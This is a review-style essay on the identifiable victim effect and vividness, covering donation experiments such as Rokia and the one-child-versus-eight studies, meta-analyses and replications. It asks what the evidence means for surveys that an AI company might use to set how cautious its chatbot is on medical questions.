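# The identifiable victim effect and vividness in case-based value elicitation

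## Identified victims, statistical victims and questions about cases

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help or concern to a particular person in need than to people with the same need who appear only as a number. The economist Thomas Schelling described the contrast behind it in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He expected strangers to flood the post office with small change for her. He then imagined a report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would decline and slightly more patients would die preventable deaths. He thought few people would cry over that or get out their checkbooks. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) quoted this passage at the start of *Explaining the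 “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, which they believed was the first systematic study of the effect.

Schelling's girl is an *identified victim*, a particular person already determined to be the one harmed or at risk. A victim can be identified in this sense even if nobody knows her name or has seen her face. The extra patients who would die in Massachusetts are *statistical victims*, people known only as part of a number or a rate. When the legislature votes on the tax, nobody can say who they will be.

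The usual real example is Jessica McClure, who fell down an abandoned well in Midland, Texas, in October 1987, when she was eighteen months old. She was trapped for 58 hours while a huge television audience followed the rescue. The public gave her family over $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein remark that similar sums spent on preventive care for children could save hundreds of lives, though they give no calculation.

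The story has changed slightly in the retelling. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, write that people sent the money for the rescue effort, whereas Jenni and Loewenstein date the gifts to the months after it. Newspaper reports fit the later date better. According to Deseret News' *1 year later Jessica unveils a monument to her rescue* (1988), a local bank held a fund for her medical bills and any counselling she might need, and President Reagan sent it $1,000. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An epilogue to '87 rescue saga* (2011), she gained access to a trust fund of up to $800,000 at 25. So most of the donors were probably giving to a child who still needed operations but whose life was no longer in danger. The case therefore illustrates sympathy well, but it is a poor measure of what people will pay to save a life. It also has no comparison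 group, so nobody knows what the same donors would have given to eight trapped children, or to one child they knew nothing about.

### Four features that change together

Schelling's two appeals differ in several ways besides whether the victim is a particular person. We are told the girl's age and hair colour, and she has Christmas to look forward to. She is the only victim, and she will certainly die without the operation. There are several Massachusetts patients, with no personal details, and each resident faces only a slightly higher risk. Any of these differences might affect whether someone donates.

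Experimenters therefore try to change one feature at a time. For example, a short appeal might read, "A hospital needs $5,000 to treat one patient. It has chosen the patient from its waiting list. Without treatment the patient will die." For each feature, the table shows a change of a few words that produces a second version of this appeal.

| Feature | Original wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
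| Whether the victim is already determined | "It has chosen the patient" | "It will choose the patient next week" |
| Personal detail | "the patient" | "the patient, Ana, who is seven and plays the trumpet" |
| Number of victims | "one patient" | "eight patients", still for $5,000 in all |
| Certainty of the harm | "will die" | "has an even chance of dying" |

Real experiments have used similar wordings. Small and Loewenstein asked people in Pittsburgh to donate towards a house for a poor family. They told some people that the charity had already chosen the family from a list of four, and told others that it would choose one later. Nobody learned which family it was. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied the number of victims and the amount of detail independently. Donors read about one person or a group, with or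 without identifying information such as a picture. This lets researchers test for a *singularity effect*, which is greater help or concern for one identified victim than for a group of identified victims.

Changing only one feature of a case is harder than it looks. To vary detail, Jenni and Loewenstein described a road accident in which the injured victim was either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. But the plain version refers to "his life", so the victim's sex changed along with the detail. Certainty is even harder to vary alone, because lowering the chance of death also lowers the expected number of deaths. Jenni and Loewenstein therefore wrote two stories about yogurt that each lead to ten expected deaths. In one, ten contaminated pots will kill the ten people who eat them. In the other, a new ingredient gives each of 1,000 buyers a 1%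 chance of dying from an allergy. But, as they concede, readers can blame a company for contamination more easily than for an allergy.

The number of victims can also be confounded with the share of those at risk whom the help would save, since a lone identified victim is always one out of one. Jenni and Loewenstein had 86 people rate the importance of two road-safety programmes. One would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die each year on American roads, and the other would save all 25 who die each year at a single interchange. Forty-four people rated the interchange programme as more important, 13 rated the national programme higher, and 29 rated them equal. Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether this preference for saving a larger share might fully explain the identifiable victim effect. Small and Loewenstein doubted it, so they varied only whether the victim was chosen before or after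 the decision to give.

### Vividness

*Vividness* is how concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture a description is. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave the most widely used definition in 1980, describing vivid information as "likely to attract and hold our attention and to excite the imagination" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Nisbett and Ross also counted closeness in time, in space or to the senses as a source of vividness. Researchers have made messages vivid by adding photographs, choosing concrete words over abstract ones, and replacing statistics with stories. The last method is the least informative for the present question, because a story usually also introduces an identified victim.

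A description can be vivid without identifying a victim. In 2000, Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, had students read warnings about alcohol. The plain version stated that drinking slows reactions and makes an accident more likely. A vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", which are easy to picture even though they involve no particular person. Another vivid version described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace", an image that has little to do with harm.

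A victim can also be identified without being vivid. In a laboratory game, Small and Loewenstein gave students $10 each in tokens and then had half of them lose the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the $10 drew a loser's number from a bag, either before or after deciding how much to share. When the number was drawn first, the loser was an identified victim because it was already settled who would receive the gift, but the giver had only a number and nothing to picture.

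### Asking about cases

*Case-based elicitation* is finding out what people value by asking them to judge particular cases instead of general rules or rates. Suppose an AI company wants to know how cautious the public would like its chatbot to be about medicine. It could tell people about Daniel, a 52-year-old who asked the chatbot one night whether his chest pain could wait until morning. The chatbot replied that it sounded like indigestion, and Daniel died of a heart attack. The company could then ask whether the chatbot should have answered him. Or it could ask how many seriously harmful answers are acceptable for every 100,000 medical questions the chatbot answers, given that refusing to answer would also leave some people worse off.

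Daniel's case combines all four features. He is a particular person with a name and an age, he is the only victim, and the harm has already happened. The case also leaves out everyone the chatbot helped. That omission comes from the company's choice of case, not from its respondents' psychology. The company could as easily have written about a woman who stayed at home with a stroke after the chatbot refused to advise her.

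Political campaigners know that identifiable victims draw more sympathy than statistical ones. Jenni and Loewenstein recall that opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement could point to specific workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could only give a number of jobs it would probably create. In the American debate over "three strikes" laws, which imprison repeat offenders for life, both sides could point to specific people. Supporters talked about people whom repeat offenders had attacked, and opponents talked about fairly harmless offenders who faced life in prison.

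Cases still have an advantage for consulting the public. Most people can say what they think about Daniel, but many have never thought about an acceptable error rate and may name a figure without much reason for it. However, people who judge cases may seem to care most about harms to a particular person, and anyone who relies on their answers may then neglect larger harms whose victims are not identified.

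A difference between the answers to the two kinds of question may be a distortion, or it may reflect something people value. A *distortion* is a change in stated values caused by a feature of the question that respondents would not, on reflection, count as a reason. If people want a stricter chatbot after reading about Daniel than after reading about "a patient", but then agree that his name should make no difference, the name has distorted their answers. But if they think it over and still hold that one certain death is worse than a 1% risk to each of a hundred people, then certainty is part of what they value, and an elicitation that hid it would lose information.

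Jenni and Loewenstein sort the features similarly. They argue that if a policy favoured familiar victims, who gets aid would depend on media coverage, and they place certainty in a grey area. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) add in *Sympathy and callousness* that there is no correct amount to give to a person in need. They see the inconsistency as the fault, and decline to say that people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. A company therefore cannot tell from the gap between two answers which one to correct.

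### One at a time or side by side

In *separate evaluation* a person judges one option alone, while in *joint evaluation* a person judges two or more side by side. Preferences can reverse between the two. Hsee (1998) found this with two sets of dinnerware, one with 24 intact pieces and the other with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favourably than people who saw only the larger set judged theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger set.

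In a 1999 review of such reversals, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues proposed that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Broken plates look bad on their own, but few people know whether 31 pieces is a lot until they see a set of 24. Small and colleagues similarly argue that people have no ready scale for judging a number of deaths, whereas a proportion runs from 0 to 100%. A question about Daniel alone is a separate evaluation, so the respondent has no second case to help them judge the number of people harmed.

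The yogurt stories provide weak evidence that the mode matters for victims as well. Of the 86 people who rated the stories separately, 26 gave more importance to the certain deaths and 6 to the uncertain ones. In a smaller group that compared the stories directly, the split was 11 to 8. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant. A reversal also doesn't show which mode to trust, and Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, treats it as an open question whether either mode is reliable.

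### Effect sizes and publication bias

Researchers report the strength of an effect in two common forms. The first, *d*, is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If people who read an appeal with a name give $5.50 on average, people who read one without a name give $5.00, and the standard deviation in each group is $2.50, then d = 0.50 / 2.50 = 0.2. Psychologists conventionally call this small. Pick one person at random from each group, and the one who saw the name will be the more generous about 56% of the time, assuming that gifts follow a bell curve. (Real gifts often pile up at nothing and at the maximum.)

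The other form, *r*, is a correlation from −1 to 1, here between seeing the name and the amount given. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so the d of 0.2 becomes an r of about 0.1. A small d is about twice the matching r, so confusing them would double or halve the apparent effect. Blondé and Girandola pooled experiments on persuasion and found an average effect of vividness on attitudes of d = 0.31, which is an r of about 0.15. Neither measure has a unit, so a d of 0.2 alone doesn't show whether people gave more money or only reported more concern.

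*Publication bias* is the overstatement of an effect that results when positive findings are published more often than null ones. Suppose the true d is 0.2 and many laboratories test for it, each with 20 people per group. With groups that small, a result in the expected direction is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.64 or more, which fewer than one laboratory in ten will find. If journals print only those results, readers will see an effect more than three times its true size, even though every experimenter was honest. Pooling studies can introduce a similar bias. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to compute d, which probably raised their average somewhat.

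### Three views

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether to worry that vivid cases distort what people say they value. Some think vivid cases do distort these answers, mainly because donors in a set of experiments gave more to one known person than to many. Others think the effect is too small to matter, a view that gained support when researchers repeated some of those experiments and found a much smaller effect. A third view is that favouring a known person can be right, so some answers that look distorted are not. These views can overlap, since someone could think the effect is both small and defensible.

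## The view that vivid cases distort what people say they value

The evidence for this view comes from experiments on helping, many of which used real money. Small (2010) calls the identifiable victim effect perhaps the most telling example of a "sympathy bias". Some victims attract far more sympathy than others, so they receive money that would help more people elsewhere. If sympathy affects survey answers in the same way, a company that asks people about Daniel and his chest pain may mistake their feelings about Daniel for their view of how cautious a chatbot should be.

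### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein began with four differences between identified and statistical victims that might explain the effect. We usually know more about identified victims, which makes them vivid. Their deaths are usually certain unless someone helps. Helping them would also save a larger share of the *reference group*, the people at risk. Finally, people usually decide whether to help after the accident that put the victim in danger, when they readily ask who is to blame but feel awkward asking what a rescue costs.

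In Jenni and Loewenstein's first study, 86 people rated the importance of dealing with various risks and another 41 compared the same risks in pairs, but nobody gave any money. Vividness made no significant difference. Among those who rated the two road accidents, 8 thought it more important to rescue the young secretary, 13 thought it more important to rescue the anonymous person, and 64 rated them equal. Timing had, if anything, the opposite of the expected effect. Twenty-four people thought it more important to find a camper before a pesticide test poisoned them, and only 12 gave priority to finding someone after the exposure. Jenni and Loewenstein suspect that this was because the testers could have decided not to spray. The preference for saving a larger share was much clearer, and it remained when people compared the options directly. Of the 41 people who compared the two road-safety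 programmes, 21 chose the one for the single interchange and only 3 chose the national one.

The participants in the second study were 121 adults recruited at Pittsburgh's airport. The first test combined all four differences to check that there was an effect to explain. People imagined running a hospital and refusing to pay for something with a 0.1% chance of saving a child's life. For some it was an experimental treatment for a child already dying of lead poisoning, and for others it was a screening programme for every child in the community. In both stories a child then died. People who had refused the treatment felt more responsible than those who had refused the screening, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

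When they varied the differences separately, most again had little effect. One news story described a driver trapped in a collapsed garage after an earthquake. Some readers learned only the victim's sex, others also read about the victim's job and family, and others saw a photograph as well. Neither addition significantly changed readers' support for closing a busy freeway to protect the victim, or how much they said they cared. The exception was again the share of deaths prevented. People gave higher priority to preventing two pedestrian deaths a year when these were two of four at a junction than when they were two of 1,700 in Pennsylvania. The gap was about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale and fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

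Jenni and Loewenstein suspected that the share of those at risk who are saved explains the whole effect. If so, this counts against the view that vivid cases distort values. Vividness had no effect in either study, and people still preferred the programme that saved a larger share even when they could see that both would save 25 lives. They seem to regard the share saved as a reason for their choice, so its influence would not count as distortion under the definition.

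However, the size of a reference group often depends on how somebody describes the risk. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population with one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. The number of deaths is the same, and they see no good reason to treat the diseases differently. Someone who prefers to save "all 25" might give up the preference after seeing how easily a writer can change the reference group, but Jenni and Loewenstein did not test this.

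### Choosing the victim before or after the gift

In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory game, 76 students played, and givers decided how much of $10 to share with a loser. They gave an average of $3.42 when they drew the loser's number before deciding and $2.12 when they drew it afterwards (d of about 0.6). Nearly the same proportion gave something in both versions (85% and 81%), but 46% gave at least half the money when the loser was already determined, compared with 19% when the loser was not.

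The Habitat for Humanity appeal produced a smaller difference. The 234 people who received it had each just earned $5 for filling in a survey. They gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not, a difference that was only just significant (d of about 0.26). This time, more people gave something when the family had already been chosen (70% against 57%).

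These experiments are the clearest evidence for the view, because the givers learned nothing about the victim that could justify a larger gift. Donors might have trusted a charity more if it had already chosen a family, so Small and Loewenstein showed the appeal to another 42 students, who thought the house was equally likely to be built and the family equally needy in both versions.

The same students also reported about equal sympathy and responsibility for the family in both versions. Small and Loewenstein admit that they have no evidence about the psychological cause. They suggest that people feel less when they only imagine a donation than when they have to part with money. This is plausible, and it gives a reason to expect a weaker effect in surveys about values, since most of those are hypothetical too.

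### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known evidence comes from four experiments by Small and colleagues, with 544 participants on or around a university campus in Pennsylvania. Each person earned $5 for completing questionnaires and then received a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. One version of the letter described and pictured Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali who was in danger of starving. The other gave statistics about hunger, including three million children short of food in Malawi and eleven million people needing food aid in Ethiopia.

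In Study 1 (121 people), those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. The difference is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. However, researchers who later repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues found no effect. Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as an example. They then gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics, so the lesson almost removed the difference, but only by reducing the gifts to Rokia.

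The letters differ in the number of victims, the personal detail and the picture, so they do not isolate the effect of identification. The letter about Rokia also said that a gift would change her life for the better and listed what the charity would provide for her, including food, education and medical care, while the statistical letter described only the problem. Some donors may have given more to Rokia because they could see what their money would achieve.

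Small and colleagues expected sympathy to explain the results, so they asked people how upsetting the situation was, how sympathetic and touched they felt, whether they had a moral responsibility to help, and whether giving was appropriate. The combined score did not differ significantly between people who read the Rokia letter and people who read the statistics, or between those who had read the lesson and those who hadn't. This weakens the emotional explanation considerably, since the donors who gave more than twice as much did not report clearly stronger feelings. Small and colleagues point out that feelings and gifts were more closely correlated among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (r = 0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). But with about 30 people per group, this gap could easily be due to chance.

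Readers in Study 1 who learned that people react "more strongly" to specific victims might also have concluded that the researchers wanted them to give Rokia less. In Study 2, all 99 participants received a lesson, but half read that people react more strongly to specific victims and half that people react less strongly to statistics. The four groups' average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43, with no significant differences. The wording therefore probably does not explain Study 1's results, although a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in groups of about 25. Study 2 also had no group without a lesson, so it cannot show that either wording reduced gifts.

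Study 3 replaced the lesson with the statistics themselves. Its 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics, and $1.43 after reading both. Adding the statistics about need to Rokia's story made people less generous. Small and colleagues concede that the statistics may have dampened sympathy or made a gift to one child seem too small to matter.

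In Study 4, 165 people answered a few questions before they saw the letter. Some did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object moves in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". After the questions about feelings, they gave $2.34 to Rokia and $1.45 in response to the statistics. After the arithmetic, they gave $1.19 to Rokia and $1.54 in response to the statistics. This is the best evidence in the four studies that feeling matters, because arithmetic about moving objects does not make Rokia's share of the world's hunger look smaller. However, there was no third group that answered no questions, so we can't tell whether the arithmetic reduced the gifts to Rokia or the questions about feelings raised them.

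### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, found that people did not offer more to help eight identified victims than to help one. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give towards a drug for sick children whose lives were in danger. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000), whether it was for one child or for eight. All the children were identified victims, since the hospital already knew who was ill, and only their number and the amount of personal detail varied. The table gives the average amount students said they would donate, in shekels.

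| What the student learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the child or children were ill | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Personal detail raised the amounts for one child but not for eight. Even for one child, the increase over the plain description was significant only when the students saw a picture. The amounts within each group varied widely, so the individual averages are unreliable and aren't good evidence, for example, that knowing a child's age makes people less generous.

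In a second experiment, 112 students also rated their feelings. They offered 53 shekels for one child with a name and picture and 36 for one child without them. Their distress (feeling "worried, upset and sad") averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale when the child had a name and picture and 4.0 otherwise. For eight children, distress was 4.4 with or without these details. In a third experiment, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. On average, they gave 6.4 shekels to one child with a name and picture and 3.2 to eight such children (d of about 0.7). They again reported more distress about the single child.

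In their paper on the singularity effect, Kogut and Ritov found that students still said they would give more for one child than for eight when the cost per child was the same. Students said they would give 39 shekels when the request was 200,000 shekels for one child, and 28 when it was 1.6 million for eight. This tested the objection that the eight children had looked like a less urgent case because each family had to find only an eighth of the money.

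Kogut and Ritov also suggest that vividness didn't matter to Jenni and Loewenstein's participants because each of them judged several victims, which may have been like looking at a group. If so, a survey with one case is more open to distortion than a survey with twenty. They also warn that all their own victims were attractive young children from the same society as the donors, and that less appealing victims may produce no effect. Daniel is 52, so he could easily be one of these less appealing victims.

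### How sympathy could change an answer

Loewenstein and Small gave the fullest account of the emotional mechanism in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* (2007). They describe sympathy as caring but irrational, and deliberation as rational but uncaring. Someone who reads about one particular person can easily imagine that person's situation and feels sympathy or distress. The feeling may lead directly to help. It may also do so through deliberation, because people moved by a victim are good at finding reasons why that victim deserves help.

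Statistics arouse little feeling. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic contrasts the effort people make to rescue one person with their inaction over genocide, and he connects that inaction with numbing as the number of victims grows. On this account, thinking harder reduces sympathy for an identified victim but has little effect on sympathy for statistical victims, because there is hardly any to reduce. The results for Rokia fit this pattern. The account may also extend beyond sympathy, since Small and Loewenstein found in *The Devil you Know* that people punish identified wrongdoers more harshly than unidentified ones.

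The route through deliberation is more worrying for a survey. A respondent who feels sorry for Daniel might not mention him and instead write a sensible paragraph about the duty to refer people to a doctor. The company would then mistake a feeling about one man for a considered principle.

If sympathy is the cause, respondents should want a stricter chatbot when they see Daniel's name and photograph than when they read about "a patient". One dead user might affect them more than eight. The effect should shrink if they first do some arithmetic or see the total number of people harmed. A vivid description of the woman who stayed at home with a stroke should instead make them favour a chatbot that refuses less. The people who report the strongest feelings should change their answers most.

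The evidence on that last point is poor. Besides the null results for Rokia and the Habitat family, Kogut and Ritov found differences in distress but none in "sympathy and compassion". They suggest that people feel obliged to report compassion for any sick child, so the question can't detect differences. Yet their paper on the singularity effect, which asked about gifted children from poor families, found more sympathy for a single child with a name and picture than for a single child without them. It is hard to say in advance which feeling should differ, and an explanation that can appeal to whichever feeling does is hard to refute.

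### How the share saved could change an answer

The proportion mechanism relies only on people finding a proportion of lives easier to judge than a number, so it doesn't require sympathy. Saving a lone identified victim means saving one out of one, the highest possible proportion.

On this account, the denominator should affect responses, but Daniel's name and photograph should not. Respondents should be more concerned if they read that Daniel was one of five people who asked about chest pain that night than if they read that he was one of two million who asked a medical question that month. This difference should persist when they see both descriptions side by side, as it did for most people who had a preference about the road programmes. Asking about rates instead of cases would not solve the problem, because whoever writes the question also chooses the rate's denominator.

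The donation experiments support sympathy over proportion as the explanation. In Kogut and Ritov's experiments, the drug would save either all of the children or none, so the share saved was the same for one child as for eight, yet people still gave more to the one. The arithmetic in Study 4 also supports sympathy. The Habitat appeal is less decisive than it looks. Small and Loewenstein say they kept the reference group constant because all the donors read about the same four families. But if an identified victim becomes a reference group of one, as Jenni and Loewenstein proposed, the charity's choice may have changed the share from one in four to one in one.

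Sympathy explains the results better in experiments where people give money or say how much they would give, and proportion explains them better where people rate the importance of a policy. A survey about how a chatbot should behave seems more like rating a policy. If so, the size of the group that a question mentions may affect answers more than Daniel's face does.

### From gifts to stated values

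None of these experiments asked people for a general rule, so applying them to value elicitation requires an inference. The strongest form of that inference has five premises.

1. People give more to an identified victim than to statistical victims in the same need. (Tested, with small amounts of real money.)
2. They do this because of how the victim is presented, and not because they have learned something relevant about the need or about what their help will do. (Tested well in the laboratory game and the Habitat appeal, and less well with Rokia.)
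3. People who judge a case in a survey react to it as donors react to an appeal. (Not tested.)
4. The reaction changes the general rule or value they state, and not only their verdict on that case. (Not tested.)
5. On reflection, they would not count the way the victim was presented as a reason. (Tested only indirectly.)

It follows that vivid cases distort what people say they value.

Some evidence counts against the third premise. Jenni and Loewenstein's participants had the task most like a survey about values, and vivid detail did not affect their answers. A defender can reply, with Kogut and Ritov, that these participants judged too many victims for any one victim to stand out. The premise could then still hold for surveys that present a single case, but many surveys present a series.

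The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Someone can give Rokia $3 without having any opinion about how to divide an aid budget. Similarly, a respondent might say the chatbot should have sent Daniel to hospital and still accept that it will make some mistakes in every 100,000 answers. The distortion would then arise when the company turned verdicts on cases into a rule, and the mistake would be the company's, not the respondents'.

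The lesson in Study 1 is the most obvious evidence for the fifth premise, but it is ambiguous. People who learned about the effect stopped giving more to Rokia, which could mean they had decided that her being a particular child was no reason to give more. But gifts to Rokia were also low after people did a few sums about moving objects, which didn't involve reflecting on the value of a life. The lesson may therefore have made people less emotional without changing what they regarded as a reason to give.

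A choice between one child and several is better evidence. In their paper on the singularity effect, Kogut and Ritov found that students who saw only one case gave an average of 9.5 shekels if it was a single child and 5.6 if it was a group of seven. Students who saw both cases and could give to only one gave an average of 2.3 shekels to the single child and 5.3 to the group. This suggests that people who have to choose do not think one child matters more than seven. However, students who could divide their money as they liked gave nearly equal amounts to the child and the group, which suggests that they were not paying careful attention to the numbers.

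Even if all five premises are true, they show only that people are inconsistent, as Small and colleagues concede, not that people care too much about identified victims. The lesson in Study 1 did make people consistent, and they gave about $1.30 in response to either letter, but Small and colleagues were not pleased: "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness." They add that a charity may do well to keep using a child like Rokia, since donors who felt nothing for her might give nothing to anyone. A company that consults the public isn't raising money, so it has less reason to accept the inconsistency. But if it taught its respondents about the effect and they became less concerned about Daniel, it would still have to decide whether they had corrected a mistake or merely stopped caring about him.

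## The view that the effect is too small to matter

The argument for distortion assumes that people give more to an identified victim than to statistical victims in equal need. Some researchers now doubt this. They accept that donors in Pennsylvania gave more to Rokia, but suspect that small samples and selective publication made a slight difference look large, or that there is no real difference. Most of their evidence is about money that people gave or said they would give, so it bears only indirectly on the rules people state in a survey.

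### Forty-one comparisons

Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 comparisons from 22 experiments. In each comparison, some people read about a victim with a name, an age, a picture or a story, and others read about anonymous or statistical victims. The outcome was the money people gave, or the money or time they said they would give. The average effect was r = 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10, so it was barely distinguishable from zero.

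An r of 0.05 is a d of about 0.10. If we randomly picked one person who read about the identified victim and one who did not, the first would be more generous about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the first Rokia experiment, a d of 0.10 would have been a difference of about 18 cents, whereas Small and colleagues observed one of $1.66.

The table applies the same conversion to three of the early experiments, all of which used real money. The experiments tested different things, so the rows show only how far the average lies below the results that made the effect famous.

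| Comparison | d | How often the first kind of donor gives more |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia, or statistics about hunger | 0.9 | 74% |
| One child with a name and picture, or eight | 0.7 | 69% |
| Habitat family already chosen, or not yet chosen | 0.26 | 57% |
| Average of the 41 comparisons | 0.10 | 53% |

Defenders of the effect can reasonably object that this average includes conditions in which nobody expected an effect. Lee and Feeley counted two separate comparisons from the first Rokia experiment, one among people who had read no lesson about the effect and one among people who had. The lesson was meant to remove the effect, and it nearly did. Lee and Feeley also included victims whom donors might blame for their own misfortune, although earlier researchers had found that identifying such a victim can reduce help.

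They also left out the laboratory game and the Habitat appeal, the clearest evidence that identification matters by itself, because they did not count the recipients as victims. But they also left out Jenni and Loewenstein's studies, in which vivid detail had no effect, because those studies measured ratings and not help. It is hard to say whether a different selection would have raised or lowered the average.

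### Where the average is higher

An average of 0.05 could conceal a larger effect in some circumstances. The 41 results varied more than chance alone would explain, so Lee and Feeley looked at 15 features of the experiments that might account for the variation. The number of identified victims made the clearest difference. The average was r = 0.10 for a single identified victim and −0.09 for a group, so identifying the members of a group slightly reduced help, if it had any effect. This is roughly what Kogut and Ritov had claimed. It also gives defenders of the effect a good reason to ignore the overall figure, because the eight comparisons with groups lower an average that is mostly about single victims. Even so, an r of 0.10 is a d of only about 0.2, which is still far below the early results.

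The number of victims in the other version of the appeal may matter too. The average effect was 0.13 when researchers compared an identified victim with a single unidentified one, and 0.01 when the unidentified victims were a group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and some comparisons in the second set were between an identified group and an unidentified one. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who began with Schelling, because his contrast between one girl and an unknown number of hospital patients is closer to the kind of comparison in which the effect almost vanishes. On these figures, a company has more reason to worry about the difference between "Daniel" and "a patient" than between "Daniel" and an error rate.

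Lee and Feeley conclude that the effect is reliable mainly when the appeal asks for money and the victim is a photographed child who is poor and not to blame. The evidence that these conditions matter is weak. The average effect was 0.07 in experiments with a picture and 0.01 in those without one, and only the first figure differs significantly from zero. But the two figures do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.47), so the pictures may have made no difference. The same applies to the child's poverty and innocence. Lee and Feeley also emphasise that the effect was modest even under the most favourable conditions, and none of the averages they highlight was above 0.13.

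### The largest experiment

The largest of the 41 comparisons involved 12,802 people and had an r of 0.004. It very probably comes from a mailing that Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) describe in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*. They sent a charity's appeals to 25,797 of its past donors. One letter focused on an identifiable victim and another on a statistical victim. The identifiable-victim letter did not bring in significantly larger donations. They also tracked donors' gifts to the charity's other campaigns and found some signs that a letter for one campaign reduced gifts to others, but it made no difference which letter people had received.

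This experiment's strengths are that the donors were ordinary supporters of a charity, they were spending their own money, and no researcher was present. But Lee and Feeley already included it in their average, so it isn't further evidence against the effect.

The mailing is also an imperfect guide to surveys, since many people throw away a charity's letter without reading it, whereas someone answering a survey has to read about Daniel first. Because most people who receive such letters give nothing, a correlation near zero can also correspond to a difference that a fundraiser would care about. If 5% of people responded to the statistical letter, the margin of error around an r of 0.004 with 12,802 people would still allow a response of nearly 6% to the letter about the identifiable victim. The mailing rules out anything like the result for Rokia, but it does not rule out a small effect among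 people who pay attention.

### Correcting for unpublished results

Lee and Feeley saw little sign of publication bias. They plotted the size of each effect against its precision. If journals had rejected small studies with disappointing results, one side of the plot should have looked empty, but the plot did not look seriously lopsided to them. This test is rough because it relies on judging the plot's shape by eye.

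Their method of averaging also limits the weight given to a large study. A *random-effects* average allows the true effect to differ between settings, so it treats even a huge study as evidence about one setting among many. If true effects typically varied by about 0.1 around their mean, a study of 12,802 people would get only about twice the weight of a study of 100. Almost all of any exaggeration in the small studies would then remain in the average.

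Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which doesn't require the analyst to decide in advance whether there is publication bias. The method starts with many models of how the published results came about. These models differ in whether they include a real effect, whether that effect varies, and whether journals favour positive results.

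The models that include publication bias correct for it in two main ways. The first is to estimate how much less likely non-significant results are to be published. If suspiciously many results fall just past the threshold for significance and few fall just short of it, some non-significant results are probably missing, so the model gives more weight to those that were published. The second way uses study size. Selective publication exaggerates effects most in small studies, so the model fits a line relating effect size to study size and extends it to estimate the effect in an extremely large study.

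The analyst then checks how well each model predicted the results, gives more weight to the models that predicted them better, and averages their estimates. Maier and colleagues found moderate evidence of publication bias. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, and the averaged estimate was r = 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004. With an effect of that size, a donor who saw an identified victim would be more generous than a donor who did not 50.1% of the time.

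This estimate deserves some caution. It is so close to zero partly because it is an average that gives most of the weight to models with no effect. Every correction of this kind also has the problem that small studies may find larger effects because they were better at producing them, and not only because journals selected them. In a laboratory, people read the whole appeal, and the researcher chooses a victim likely to move them. If the effect really is stronger there than in a mailing, a correction based on study size may remove part of a genuine difference. The reanalysis gives a strong reason to distrust the average of 0.05, but finding out how careful readers would respond requires a new experiment.

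### Repeating the experiments with more people

Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication, publishing their plan before collecting data. They repeated the comparison between Rokia and the statistics, but asked people what they would give instead of letting them give real money. They estimated that the type of victim accounted for 0% of the variation in these hypothetical gifts, with an interval reaching up to 0.3%. In the original experiment by Small and colleagues, it accounted for about 17% of the variation in gifts among people who had not read the lesson.

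That interval's upper bound is a d of about 0.11, so the replication is clearly inconsistent with the original result but barely consistent with Lee and Feeley's average. We can't tell from it whether the effect is very small or absent.

Kogut and Ritov's claim about one child and eight did no better when retested. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, which had used 112 students (Majumder and colleagues give the number as 120 in one place). They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 1,835.

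The participants read about either one or eight sick children who would die unless $500,000 was raised for a new drug. Some also learned the names and ages and saw a picture. All of them then imagined they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. Majumder and colleagues added two versions that described the children as American or Russian.

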